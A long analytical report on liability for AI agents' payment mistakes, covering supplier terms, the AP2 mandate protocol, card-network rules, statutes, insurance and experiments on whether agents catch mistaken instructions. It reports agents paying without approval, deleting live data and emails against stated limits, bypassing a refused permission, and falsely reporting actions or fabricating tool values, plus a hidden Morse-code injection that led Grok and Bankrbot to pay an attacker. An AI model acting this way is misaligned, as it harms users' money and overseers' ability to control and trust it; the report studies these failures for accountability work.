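The reimbursement rules assume that the criminal deceived a human being, such as a consumer who reads a forged invoice, believes it and pays. Coyle warns that the rules may not cover the loss if the consumer's AI agent reads the same invoice and pays it. The payment may still be authorised, but the consumer made no judgment about it, and it is unclear what it would mean for software to be deceived or to take reasonable care. A consumer might therefore have less protection after delegating the payment than after making the same mistake in person. The rules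 do not help a consumer who types an extra zero, whether they pay directly or through an agent, because nobody deceived them.

In a July 2026 consultation on payment regulation, the British government asked whether AI agents require new rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised transactions, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026). The government's plan for the use of AI in financial services also identifies uncertainty about liability, consent and fraud as a barrier to adoption. The government does not yet propose in either document who should pay.

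Ashfords, a law firm, thinks the hardest disputes will concern payments that pass authentication and fit a broad permission but still surprise the user. Its examples include an agent that misreads an update and pays a genuine invoice twice. Few people would trust an agent with their money if they bore the loss from every payment the system allowed, but making the provider cover every surprise could make useful agents too expensive to offer. A new rule on unauthorised transactions could help with the duplicate if it treated the second payment as outside the agent's permission. It would not cover the $100,000 the employee asked for, because that payment was authorised.

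## What do contracts, payment schemes and statutes now say about AI agents' mistakes?

When the payee has spent the money and the bank followed the payment order, the firm's remaining claim is against the company that supplied the agent. That claim depends largely on their contract, which the supplier usually writes. Card networks are starting to keep records of what users ask agents to buy, and American Express has promised to cover some agents' errors. Statutes offer the firm limited help, because many of the rules on defective products cover injury and property damage, and the firm has only lost money.

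### What one supplier's terms provide

OpenAI sells agents called Dots, which can buy things with a payment method the user provides. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make the user responsible for the agents' actions and for "transactions made on your behalf". The user must also give clear instructions, set suitable limits, review what the agent does and monitor the accounts it spends from.

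The clause treats specification errors and execution errors alike. A user who types $100,000 by mistake is responsible for the payment, and so is a user who correctly types $10,000 but whose agent pays twice. In Case 4, the user might argue that the agent did not make the second payment on their behalf, since nobody asked for it. But in the same clause, OpenAI tells users to report any errors promptly to their bank or payment provider, so it evidently foresaw errors and expected somebody else to deal with them. The bank usually owes nothing if it followed the order, though a prompt report may give it a chance to cancel the payment.

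OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) limits what individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK can recover. It provides the service "as is", does not promise that the service will be accurate or free of errors, and excludes liability for lost profits and other indirect losses. It also caps OpenAI's total liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If a self-employed builder pays $20 a month and the agent wastes $10,000, the builder can recover at most $240.

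Western Union offered telegraph customers such as Primrose a higher liability limit for an extra fee, but the *Terms of Use* include no such option.

Users must also take most disputes to individual arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. They can still bring individual claims in small claims court, which would be more practical for a $300 late fee.

The cap and the disclaimers apply only as far as the law allows. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that courts might find a term that puts all responsibility on the user unconscionable and refuse to enforce it. It adds that contract terms cannot override section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which is partly why suppliers use confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size, and why many agents still do not buy entirely on their own.

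### What businesses can negotiate

Companies that buy OpenAI's services for their staff have separate agreements, but the clause on agents applies to them too. OpenAI also agrees to indemnify some business customers against third parties' claims that the system's output infringes their intellectual property, but this doesn't cover a customer's loss when its agent pays the wrong supplier.

*Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes a similar pattern across the industry. If an agent wrongly authorises a payment to a supplier, for example, disclaimers often free the software company from responsibility, even if the customer set up the agent correctly. The customer can therefore bear the loss from an execution error it did nothing to cause.

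Business contracts also commonly exclude indirect losses and cap liability for other losses at the fees the customer paid. In Case 3, if paying the wrong invoice delays a delivery and costs the firm $2,000, the software company will probably call that an indirect loss and refuse to pay it. The second $10,000 in Case 4 is easier to describe as a direct loss, so the exclusion may not apply, but the cap still limits what the firm recovers.

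Clifford Chance also warns that older contracts often give customers no right to see an agent's logs or to get the supplier's help with an investigation. In Case 3, lack of access to the logs could decide the dispute, because they may be the only evidence of whether the agent saw both open invoices and so should have asked.

Customers that spend heavily or commission a custom agent may be able to negotiate warranties, broader indemnities, higher caps and access to logs. Buyers of off-the-shelf tools usually have less bargaining power, though the firm expects suppliers to offer better terms over time, as cloud-software companies did. A customer with enough bargaining power could ask the supplier to refund any payment that departs from the customer's instruction. Both sides would then need a reliable record of the instruction.

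### A signed record of what the user approved

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide such a record. It has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards. AP2 is still closer to a design than an established practice. As of July 28, 2026, Lumar, a software company that tracks such standards, had found no verified case of an outside company using it in live commerce.

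The protocol uses signed digital authorisations called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Altering a mandate after the user signs it invalidates the signature, so the merchant and payment companies can detect the change.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to use mandates. If the user is present, these steps follow:

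1. The agent assembles a purchase, and the merchant signs a checkout listing the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts a checkout mandate and a payment mandate.
3. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen that runs on fixed code instead of a language model, shows both mandates to the user.
4. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
5. The merchant and the payment companies check the mandates and return signed receipts.

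To have the agent buy something later, the user instead approves "open" mandates that contain limits. The agent finds a purchase within those limits and signs "closed" mandates for it with its own key. The merchant and payment companies then check the purchase against the limits, again using fixed code.

The main fields come from AP2's *Payment Mandate* and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. The examples show how a firm might fill them in to pay a supplier:

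| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction ID | A code computed from the merchant's signed checkout, which ties the payment to it | The code for the supplier's checkout |
| Payee | The merchant's identifier and name | The supplier |
| Payment amount | The currency and the sum in its smallest unit | 1000000, meaning $10,000.00 |
| Payment instrument | The card or account to charge | The firm's company card |
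| Execution date | When to pay; if blank, immediately | Blank |
| Amount range (open mandate) | A maximum and, optionally, a minimum | No more than $11,000 |
| Allowed payees (open mandate) | The merchants the agent may pay | Only the supplier |
| Recurrence and budget (open mandate) | How often the agent may reuse the mandate, and the total it may spend | Once a month, up to $120,000 |
| Line items (open checkout mandate) | Acceptable items and the quantity of each | Invoice 1042, quantity one |

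Mandates can also include creation and expiry times. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, which limits how long a mistaken instruction can do damage.

A developer can still introduce an error when filling in the fields. In the documentation, the maximum of an amount range must be a whole number of cents, but the example below it gives 100.50. If one program writes a $10,000 limit as 1,000,000 cents and another reads that number as dollars, the limit becomes a hundred times higher than the user approved, even though the user's signature is valid.

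### What the record proves about a wrong payment

AP2 currently suits card purchases better than bank transfers, so suppose the supplier in the payment cases accepts cards and issues a signed checkout for its invoice.

In Case 1, the supplier's checkout is for $10,000 and the employee types $100,000. If the employee is present, the record contains both figures, and anyone who compares them can see that one is wrong. This is an improvement on a bank transfer, where the bank often sees only the order. If the employee enters $100,000 as the maximum in an open mandate, the mistake may cost nothing, because the agent can still pay the $10,000 invoice within that limit.

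The record is less helpful if the employee mistypes a bid for a used machine, entering $100,000 instead of $10,000. The seller's checkout is then also for $100,000, and the signed mandate proves that the employee approved that sum but cannot prove that they meant $10,000. The specification describes a verified record as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw".

Case 3 is harder because the agent has to interpret "the open invoice" before it can draft a mandate. If the mandate lists only invoice 1042 and the employee approves it, the record proves that the employee approved the payment but does not show whether the employee remembered that invoice 1043 was also open. If the mandate lists both invoices as acceptable and sets the quantity at one, paying either invoice complies with it.

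Neither mandate has a standard field for the employee's original words. Version 0.1 of AP2 had a "prompt playback" field for the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language. Version 0.2 has no similar field, so an adjudicator who wants to know what the employee typed has to ask for the deployer's logs.

AP2 lets a merchant prevent this kind of dispute. In an example from its earlier version, a user asks for two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible, for no more than $1,000. Three types of seat fit the request, and the merchant can require the user to choose. The current version also lets merchants bring the user back to approve the final purchase. In Case 3, the supplier could ask the firm which invoice it wanted to pay. But merchants may prefer not to ask, since every extra question gives the customer a chance to abandon the sale.

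The record is most useful in Case 4. If the employee signed one open mandate for a single payment and the agent then signed two closed mandates, the record shows one instruction and two payments, and the receipts show that both went through. This is strong evidence of an execution error, without the employee having to prove what they were thinking.

The protocol is designed to prevent duplicates as well as record them. An agent must not present another open mandate until it receives a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. But this rule depends partly on the agent obeying it, and the agent in Case 4 is already malfunctioning. If the agent retries with the same checkout, the transaction ID stays the same and another company can recognise the duplicate. Requesting a new checkout from the supplier changes the ID, which hides the duplicate in the same way that a new order number hides a duplicate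 bank transfer.

### When a user approves the agent's mistake

The agent drafts what the user signs, so a user can take on responsibility for the agent's error by approving it. In an example from AP2's first version, an agent chooses blue shoes when the user asked for red. If the user approves a cart containing the blue shoes, the signed cart is evidence against the user. If the agent buys them without approval and the user's mandate specified red, the mandate is evidence that the agent departed from it.

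This is close to the distinction between specification and execution errors, except that the purchase is compared with the cart the user signed instead of the user's original request. The agent made a mistake by choosing blue shoes, but it correctly executed the cart the user approved. Holding the user to that approval may be fair when the screen shows two pairs of shoes. It is harder to defend when a user approves 40 purchases a day and the error is one digit in a product code.

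The value of the signature also depends on who controls the trusted surface. In one model, a company other than the agent's supplier issues the user's digital credential and vouches for the approval screen. In another, the merchant trusts the agent's supplier to obtain the user's consent and sign the mandate with the supplier's own key. The second model may be enough for a merchant that wants to be paid, but in a dispute with the user, the supplier would be relying on a record it signed itself.

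AP2 leaves the payment networks to decide who is liable. Its first version included a guide to evidence in common disputes, which it described as non-binding. That version also suggested that responsibility should usually fall on the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and on the AI agent only if a crucial decision by the agent was wrong. Since software cannot pay, someone would still have to decide in that case whether the developer or the deployer covers the loss.

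### Visa and Mastercard

Mastercard introduced its own record, Verifiable Intent, on March 5, 2026. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, announced that Mastercard had developed it with Google. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*, the record links the consumer's identity, their instructions and the outcome of the purchase. The consumer, merchant, bank and network can all consult it to check whether the agent stayed within its permission (Payments Industry Intelligence, *Mastercard to strengthen trust in agentic commerce*).

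None of this settles who pays when the agent exceeds that permission. Mastercard more modestly describes the data that agents provide as an audit trail merchants may use to avoid or resolve disputes. In a chargeback, a card issuer takes a disputed payment back from the merchant. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, reports that Mastercard's public chargeback guide from May 2026 has no category specifically for agents' errors. A customer whose agent bought the wrong thing therefore has to fit the complaint into another category, such as goods that were not as agreed.

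Visa released a new framework for agents' payments on April 18, 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). In Europe, Visa links purchases in its trial programme to a verified user and that user's explicit instruction. TinyFish reports that Visa's rules require payment instructions from the cardholder and require companies to keep order confirmations for 120 days.

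These records show what was ordered better than they show why. TinyFish gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend up to $500 at travel merchants and books a flight the user did not want. The account was valid, the price was within the limit and the merchant did nothing wrong. Resolving the dispute requires knowing what the user asked for and why the agent chose that flight.

Visa's consulting arm has written that purchases made when no human is present need new "liability frameworks". Worldpay, a payment processor, considers the division of losses among merchants, card issuers and agent platforms largely unresolved, except in cases of straightforward fraud. Large merchants can sometimes shift the risk to the agent's supplier by contract, but TinyFish notes that small merchants usually cannot.

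The Consumer Bankers Association has also warned that agents which duplicate purchases or act on ambiguous instructions could overwhelm the present system with disputes, according to Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk*. The article is based on a release from a company that sells help with chargebacks and therefore has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger.

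### American Express promises to cover agents' errors

American Express has gone further than the other two networks. On April 14, 2026, it announced protection against erroneous purchases by registered AI agents (Fortune, 2026). This may be easier for American Express to organise because it usually issues its own cards as well as running the network.

The promise was for the future, and its scope is narrow. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets these conditions:

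1. The customer must use an eligible American Express credit card issued in the United States.
2. The agent must be registered with American Express and use its software for agents' purchases.
3. The agent must send American Express the purchase intent that the customer authenticated.
4. The purchase must depart from that intent.
5. The customer must first try to return the purchase to the merchant, where possible.

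A successful claim covers the full price and other reasonable charges that the customer incurred directly from the error. American Express may refuse a claim if the intent was subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. Customers keep their ordinary right to dispute a purchase. The company can change these terms at any time and planned to publish the full version later. As of April 14, it was still developing the specification for registering agents.

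The fourth condition limits this protection to execution errors. In Case 4, a customer who authorised one purchase and received two would have a good claim. In Case 1, the agent spent the $100,000 the customer authorised, so there would be no execution error to cover. Case 3 would depend on how the agent recorded "the open invoice". If the customer authenticated invoice 1042 and the agent paid invoice 1043, the mismatch would be easy to prove. If the agent misunderstood the request and the customer authenticated the misunderstanding, the payment would match the record and American Express could refuse the claim.

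Still, the promise could cover some users' losses for which their agent's supplier disclaims liability. American Express lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the companies supporting its project. If OpenAI registered its agents and sent the required data, a user could recover the full price of a mistaken purchase from American Express, while OpenAI's liability might be capped at $240. The published terms do not specify whether American Express would then seek to recover the money from the merchant or the agent's supplier, or bear the loss itself.

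### California removes one defence

California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Air Canada had tried a similar argument two years earlier, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A chatbot on its website told a passenger that he could apply for a discounted bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The chatbot gave wrong information and did not make a payment, so the case is only a partial guide to agents that spend money.

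Under Assembly Bill 316, the deployer in Case 4 could not escape a claim by arguing that the model caused the double payment autonomously, but it could still rely on a valid liability cap in its contract. The bill does not create a new right to compensation. The claimant still has to show that the defendant owed them a legal duty, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else's carelessness.

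The law helps the firm in Case 1 even less. There, the deployer can defend itself by saying that the agent did exactly what the employee asked, without having to argue that the agent acted autonomously.

### Why product liability law rarely covers lost money

A firm that recovers only $240 under its contract might sue in tort instead, arguing that the deployer carelessly built a defective agent. In the United States, the economic loss rule often blocks such a claim, because a buyer who loses only money from a defective product must usually rely on the contract.

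The US Supreme Court applied the rule in *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Companies that had chartered supertankers sued the turbine manufacturer after faulty parts damaged the turbines and put the ships out of service. Nobody was hurt and no other property was damaged. The court rejected the tort claim, reasoning that commercial parties can negotiate warranties and decide who should insure against a product that fails. It was applying maritime law, but many state courts follow similar reasoning.

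The second $10,000 in Case 4 is a loss of this kind. The firm could, in theory, have negotiated protection against duplicate payments, so a court would probably limit it to what the contract allows, subject to the cap. That argument is less convincing when the customer is a sole trader who accepted standard terms online and could not change them.

Courts make exceptions for fraud, some negligent misstatements and some professional services, among others. A firm could argue that a company offering to manage its accounts payable is more like an accountant than a turbine manufacturer. That argument would be stronger if the company's staff reviewed the payments.

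The EU's revised Product Liability Directive leads to a similar result in a different way. EU countries must put it into their national laws, and it applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

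But the directive compensates only natural persons, so the firm in the payment cases cannot use it. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. Pure economic loss does not by itself support a claim. A family may be able to recover its losses under the directive if a defective agent deletes its photographs, but if the agent sends its savings to a stranger, the family has to rely on contract law, payment rules or other national law.

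The European Commission also proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made some fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Insurance against a faulty agent

Some insurers cover losses that arise when an AI system performs badly. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold such cover since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla introduced a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. But the organisation that drafts much of the standard wording for American insurers has published optional clauses, for use from January 2026, that exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so even without the clauses they would rarely pay for a mistaken transfer.

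Insurance based on a system's performance suits execution errors better than specification errors. An insurer can test how often an agent pays the wrong sum when the instruction is correct, and price the risk. But when an employee types an extra zero, the agent performs no worse than usual. To cover that mistake, the insurer would have to assess the firm's staff and approval procedures as well as the software.

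If the deployer insures itself against customers' claims, the insurer ordinarily pays only what the deployer owes. A contract that caps the deployer's liability at $240 therefore also caps the insurer's payment to the customer at $240, however large the policy is. A customer that wants protection against a $10,000 duplicate needs a higher cap or its own policy.

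## Can an AI agent notice that an instruction is mistaken?

Article 4A assumes that a bank's machine reads only the account number in a payment order. An AI agent can also read the invoice, the ledger and the supplier's emails, so it could notice that an order for $100,000 doesn't match a bill for $10,000. In experiments from 2026, the newest models usually stopped when their tools showed them a conflict, but did much worse when nothing prompted them to look for one. People who are asked to confirm an agent's actions also miss many problems.

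### Two records that both fit

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that closely resembles Case 3. In one of its 16 tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations are under that name. The researchers kept each instruction the same and changed only the agent's search results. They tested 36 earlier models and three that were among the newest in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

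| What the search returned | Earlier models: share of runs in which the agent acted | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the second | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the search results showed a count of two, the newest models always opened the second record and then never acted. When the results hid the second record, the models acted about as readily as if only one existed.

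A better model would not solve that last problem. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent reads the same thing whether one record fits or two, it is equally likely to act before asking its first question in both situations. If what it reads differs somewhat, the two probabilities differ by at most the total-variation distance between the two sets of possible readings. This distance runs from 0, when nothing distinguishes the situations, to 1, when the agent can always tell them apart. At a distance of 0.3, an agent that acts on 95 percent of sound instructions must also act on at least 65 percent of mistaken ones.

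The same reasoning applies to the mistyped bid in Case 1. If the agent has no evidence of what the machine is worth or what the firm usually spends, it cannot single out the mistaken bid. It can only change how often it queries bids overall.

Whoever builds the search tool therefore partly determines the outcome. Zhao and colleagues also gave 13 earlier models a simulated shop in which two customers shared a name and postal code, and the lookup returned only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, the agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers then built a lookup that asked for a street address and returned only an account that matched it. This prevented changes to the wrong account if the customer gave the right street, and agents completed about as many tasks as when there was only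 one customer.

If the ledger tool in Case 3 returns only the first of two open invoices, the old rule on ambiguous instructions seems to protect the agent. But the firm can argue that a competent deployer would have chosen a tool that lists both.

### When the user says something untrue

A user can also tell an agent something false that its tools contradict. Zhao and colleagues tested this in a second set of tasks. For example, the user asked the agent to delete a folder and added, "It is empty," but the folder's record showed that it contained one item.

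The comparison covered 27 earlier models that nearly always deleted the folder when it really was empty. When the user wrongly said the folder was empty, these models deleted it in 28 percent of runs. When the user didn't mention whether it was empty, they deleted it with the item inside in 67 percent of runs. The newest models never acted on the false statement.

The extra sentence helped because it gave the agents something to check. An employee who writes "pay invoice 1042 in full, $100,000" is claiming that the invoice is for $100,000, and the agent can check that against the invoice. "Pay the supplier $100,000" contains no such claim. A firm can probably help its agent catch typing errors by having staff give the invoice number as well as the amount, though the experiment did not include a payment typed with an extra zero.

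Not every added claim had this effect. When the user said there was only one reservation but the search showed two, earlier models acted in 78 percent of runs, up from 65 percent. These models seem to have checked claims about a record only if they had opened it, and otherwise to have trusted them.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of problems on 17 models, all older than the newest ones in Zhao's experiment. It used 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other was the same except for a single change that should have made the agent stop, such as a missing detail or two sources that disagreed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs. Contradictory instructions were especially hard. On average, models correctly went ahead with 90 percent of the sound versions but stopped on only 41 percent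 of the contradictory ones.

In 74 percent of the failures where the problem emerged during the task, a tool had returned the warning sign before the agent failed. So if a firm's agent opened the $10,000 invoice and still paid $100,000, its access to the invoice doesn't show that it would have used the information.

### How often do agents ask?

Noticing a gap is only useful if the agent then asks about it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 computer tasks, with the goal, background information or rules unclear in some versions and missing in others. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, with four harnesses (the software that gives a model information and runs its tool calls).

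Agents succeeded in 76.5 percent of runs with full instructions and 12.5 percent of runs with the goal missing. Yet when instructions were incomplete, they asked a question in only about one in ten runs on three of the four harnesses, and in 26.6 percent on the fourth.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) found a similar effect with older and smaller models. The same model asked for clarification in 31.8 percent of runs in one harness and 10.5 percent in another. The deployer usually chooses the harness, so it has considerable control over whether its agent asks.

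Huang and colleagues left the agents' questions unanswered and estimated the benefit of an answer by replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's results on the full instructions. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5 to 36.6 percent for tasks with a missing goal, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent for tasks with a missing rule. The zero is partly due to the scoring, since agents failed if they broke a rule that nobody had told them. But a missing rule is also harder to notice, because an agent that lacks a goal can tell that something is missing, while one that lacks a rule may see a task it can finish. If a firm pays suppliers only after delivery and forgets to tell its agent, the agent will probably pay early without asking.

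### Missed errors and needless questions

An agent that checks instructions can miss a mistake or question a correct instruction, and reducing one kind of failure often increases the other. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash went ahead correctly on 91.7 percent of sound tasks but stopped on only 43.6 percent of flawed ones. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped on 79.0 percent of flawed tasks but went ahead on only 76.5 percent of sound ones, although it may have failed to act on some of them because the task was difficult rather than because it was too cautious.

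Zhao and colleagues produced the same trade-off with one sentence telling earlier models to do only what the user's words authorised. When the search returned a count of two, the share of runs in which agents acted fell from 54 to 9 percent. But for most of these models, the share also fell by more than 20 percentage points when only one record existed.

Training can help an agent both ask when it needs to and avoid needless questions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask useful questions. It asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions and judged correctly whether a question was needed in 83.95 percent of all cases. Both results were the best among the methods compared. *LHAW* (2026) also measures how much each question improves the result, which helps identify agents that succeed only by asking about everything.

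Even a fairly accurate agent will ask many needless questions if mistakes are rare. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 payments, 10 of them on mistaken instructions, and its agent catches 80 percent of the mistakes but also queries 10 percent of the correct instructions. It will catch 8 mistakes, miss 2 and ask 99 needless questions. An employee who receives 107 questions, only 8 of them about actual mistakes, may soon start approving the payments without much thought.

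### What people approve

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 people to each approve or reject 12 agent actions. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set earlier. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the file the agent is about to send contains the raw invoice data.

Participants who saw only a short description of the next step approved 55 percent of the forbidden actions. With the original restriction and a log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5 percent. With the same facts arranged to show the combined effect of those steps, they approved 24.2 percent, though the study was too small to establish that the arrangement itself helped. With the fuller versions, the median decision took 33 to 39 seconds instead of 16, and participants rejected slightly more of the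 legitimate actions.

For Case 1, this suggests that "Pay $100,000?" is a poor confirmation request, since the employee believes they typed the right figure and may see the one they expect. "Pay $100,000 against an invoice for $10,000?" shows them that the amounts conflict.

People may also approve an action because they like it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which nobody had requested. Those who had to approve every action let through 40 percent of the unrequested ones and spent about eight seconds on each decision. Nearly nine in ten approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, while about a third approved a $25 lounge pass. They seem to have welcomed the call rather than failed to notice that nobody had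 requested it.

Fewer approval requests did not make people more careful in this short session. A second group saw only the 10 actions that a model had flagged for review. These included all seven unrequested actions, which the group approved 46 percent of the time. A third group set its own rules in advance but mostly chose "ask me", and approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it was asked about.

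Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a test Anthropic published in August 2026, people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, according to the software site Hyrax. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its performance did not decline.

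Hyrax adds that users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. People seem to read one plan more carefully than a long series of small requests, although they may also reject a plan because they want the work done another way.

Some users stop reviewing actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved all actions in advance, and in 31, the request for approval gave too little information to judge the action.

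### A $20 purchase and a $100,000 transfer

A question is worth asking if the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

chance of a mistake × chance that the person catches it × loss if nobody does > cost of asking

Suppose a question costs $2 of an employee's time, and the employee always answers correctly. If a mistaken $20 purchase would be a total waste, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake is above 10 percent. If a $100,000 transfer might have been meant as $10,000, a mistake would lose $90,000, so asking is worthwhile when the chance is above 1 in 45,000. An agent should therefore accept many needless questions about large transfers and very few about small purchases. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs. Few people would want to answer a question about every grocery item to prevent an irritating mistake like that.

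If a tired employee catches only one mistake in 20, the question about the $20 purchase is never worth asking, but the question about the transfer is still worth asking if the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 2,250. Small questions also do harm if they leave the employee too tired to consider the large one carefully.

The models in these experiments did not adjust to the stakes in this way. Liu and colleagues found that agents stopped correctly on 58.5 percent of flawed tasks that would change something and 61.8 percent of those that required only a report. In one simulation, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the account lacked the funds. Ji and colleagues found that agents acted in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0 percent when it would spread through a shared system. Neither experiment covers the newest models, which may do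 better.

A deployer can use ordinary code for this check instead of leaving it to the model. The code can hold every transfer above a set sum, or look for particular contradictions. *User as Code* (2026) describes a case where a woman's mother and husband each tell her agent to wire the same $15,000 to the same person, but at different banks. A short rule groups pending transfers by recipient, amount and purpose, finds the two destinations and blocks payment until the woman decides. Such a rule catches only the contradictions its programmer anticipated, but it applies the same way to every payment.

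### Agents that don't wait for the answer

A confirmation step also fails if the agent pays before anyone replies. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four current models on 50 tasks at simulated banks, with eight attempts at each. In nine of the tasks, the agent needed approval for a particular action and amount. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon between them made the payment in 188 attempts at these tasks. In 41 of those, they paid without approval or, less often, paid the wrong amount. Grok 4.7 made neither error in 67 attempts.

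The models also made execution errors, like the one in Case 4, that asking the user a question would not have prevented. In one task, all four models credited a customer for returned payments after deducting the fees, then charged the same fees again. They did this in 27 of 32 attempts. In five of eight attempts at another task, Opus paid two suppliers everything they were still owed instead of the authorised instalments, overpaying by $21,320.

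Refusing permission doesn't always stop an agent. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) rejected several requests, but the agent continued by another route.

### Four accidents

Four incidents reported in 2026 show how these failures look outside the laboratory.

| Incident | What went wrong | Type of error | A check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde | The agent sent a stranger about $450,000 in tokens after a request for about $320 | Execution | A cap on each payment |
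| Grok and Bankrbot | A hidden message led to a transfer of about $150,000 to an attacker | Execution, through a third party's fraud | A list of approved payees |
| PocketOS | An agent working on a test system deleted the live database and its backups | Probably execution | A login that works only on the test system |
| A researcher's inbox | An agent told to "confirm before acting" deleted messages without confirmation | Execution | A block on deletion outside the model's control |

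*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes the first two. Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, gave away its entire holding of roughly 52 million tokens, about 1,400 times the value the stranger had asked for. In the second, an attacker raised the permissions of a wallet belonging to the chatbot Grok, then got Grok to decode a Morse-code message containing a payment instruction. Grok passed the instruction on to Bankrbot, a bot that could move money, and Bankrbot paid. The error was treating an attacker's message as an instruction from somebody entitled to give one, much as the agent in Case 5 treats a forged invoice as the supplier's. There was no execution error between the two programs, because Bankrbot followed the instruction it received.

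The deletion of live data at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on, is harder to classify. It is better seen as a departure from the instruction, because a reasonable reader given a task on a test system would not think it included permission to delete live data. Ji and colleagues instead attribute the deletion to underspecification, because nothing in the instruction enforced the limit to the test system. In the inbox incident, which Yan recounts, the agent began deleting despite a limit the user had expressly stated in the prompt, and the user then told it to stop.

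None of these four incidents involved a specification error, such as a payment typed with an extra zero. Such errors may still be common but go unreported, since firms have little reason to publicise their own mistakes and an agent that follows its instructions is unlikely to make the news.

### What can a log show?

A useful log of a disputed payment would contain the user's original words, everything the agent's tools returned, each tool call, and any question or warning and the reply to it. In Case 4, the log would show the duplicate, much as a signed mandate does. In Case 1, it would show the same figure in the instruction and the payment request, which suggests that the user made the mistake. It would also show whether the agent had opened the $10,000 invoice, which affects whether the firm can argue that the agent should have queried the sum.

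Some disputes require much less evidence. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* points out that a record of the payee and the amount can prove that a payment broke a spending limit, whatever anyone intended and however an attacker persuaded the agent. Such a record would be enough in the Lobstar Wilde case.

The agent's account of what it did is weaker evidence than the record of its tool calls. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents stated a value the tool had not returned, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases, depending on their instructions. They were mostly honest when the tool clearly reported its failure. Liu and colleagues recorded 115 runs in which an agent took the action and then told the user that it had not taken it. A deployer that keeps only the agent's closing message could therefore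 have a false record of whether a payment was made.

Several companies may hold parts of the evidence. Cheong, Hua and colleagues note in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that a model's trainer, its host, the application developer and the tool providers all shape what an agent does, but few of them leave evidence of their contribution. In Case 3, the deployer's log might show that the agent asked for "open invoices" and then paid one, while only the accounting company knows whether its tool returned both invoices.

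## What do these rules lead users, developers and deployers to do?

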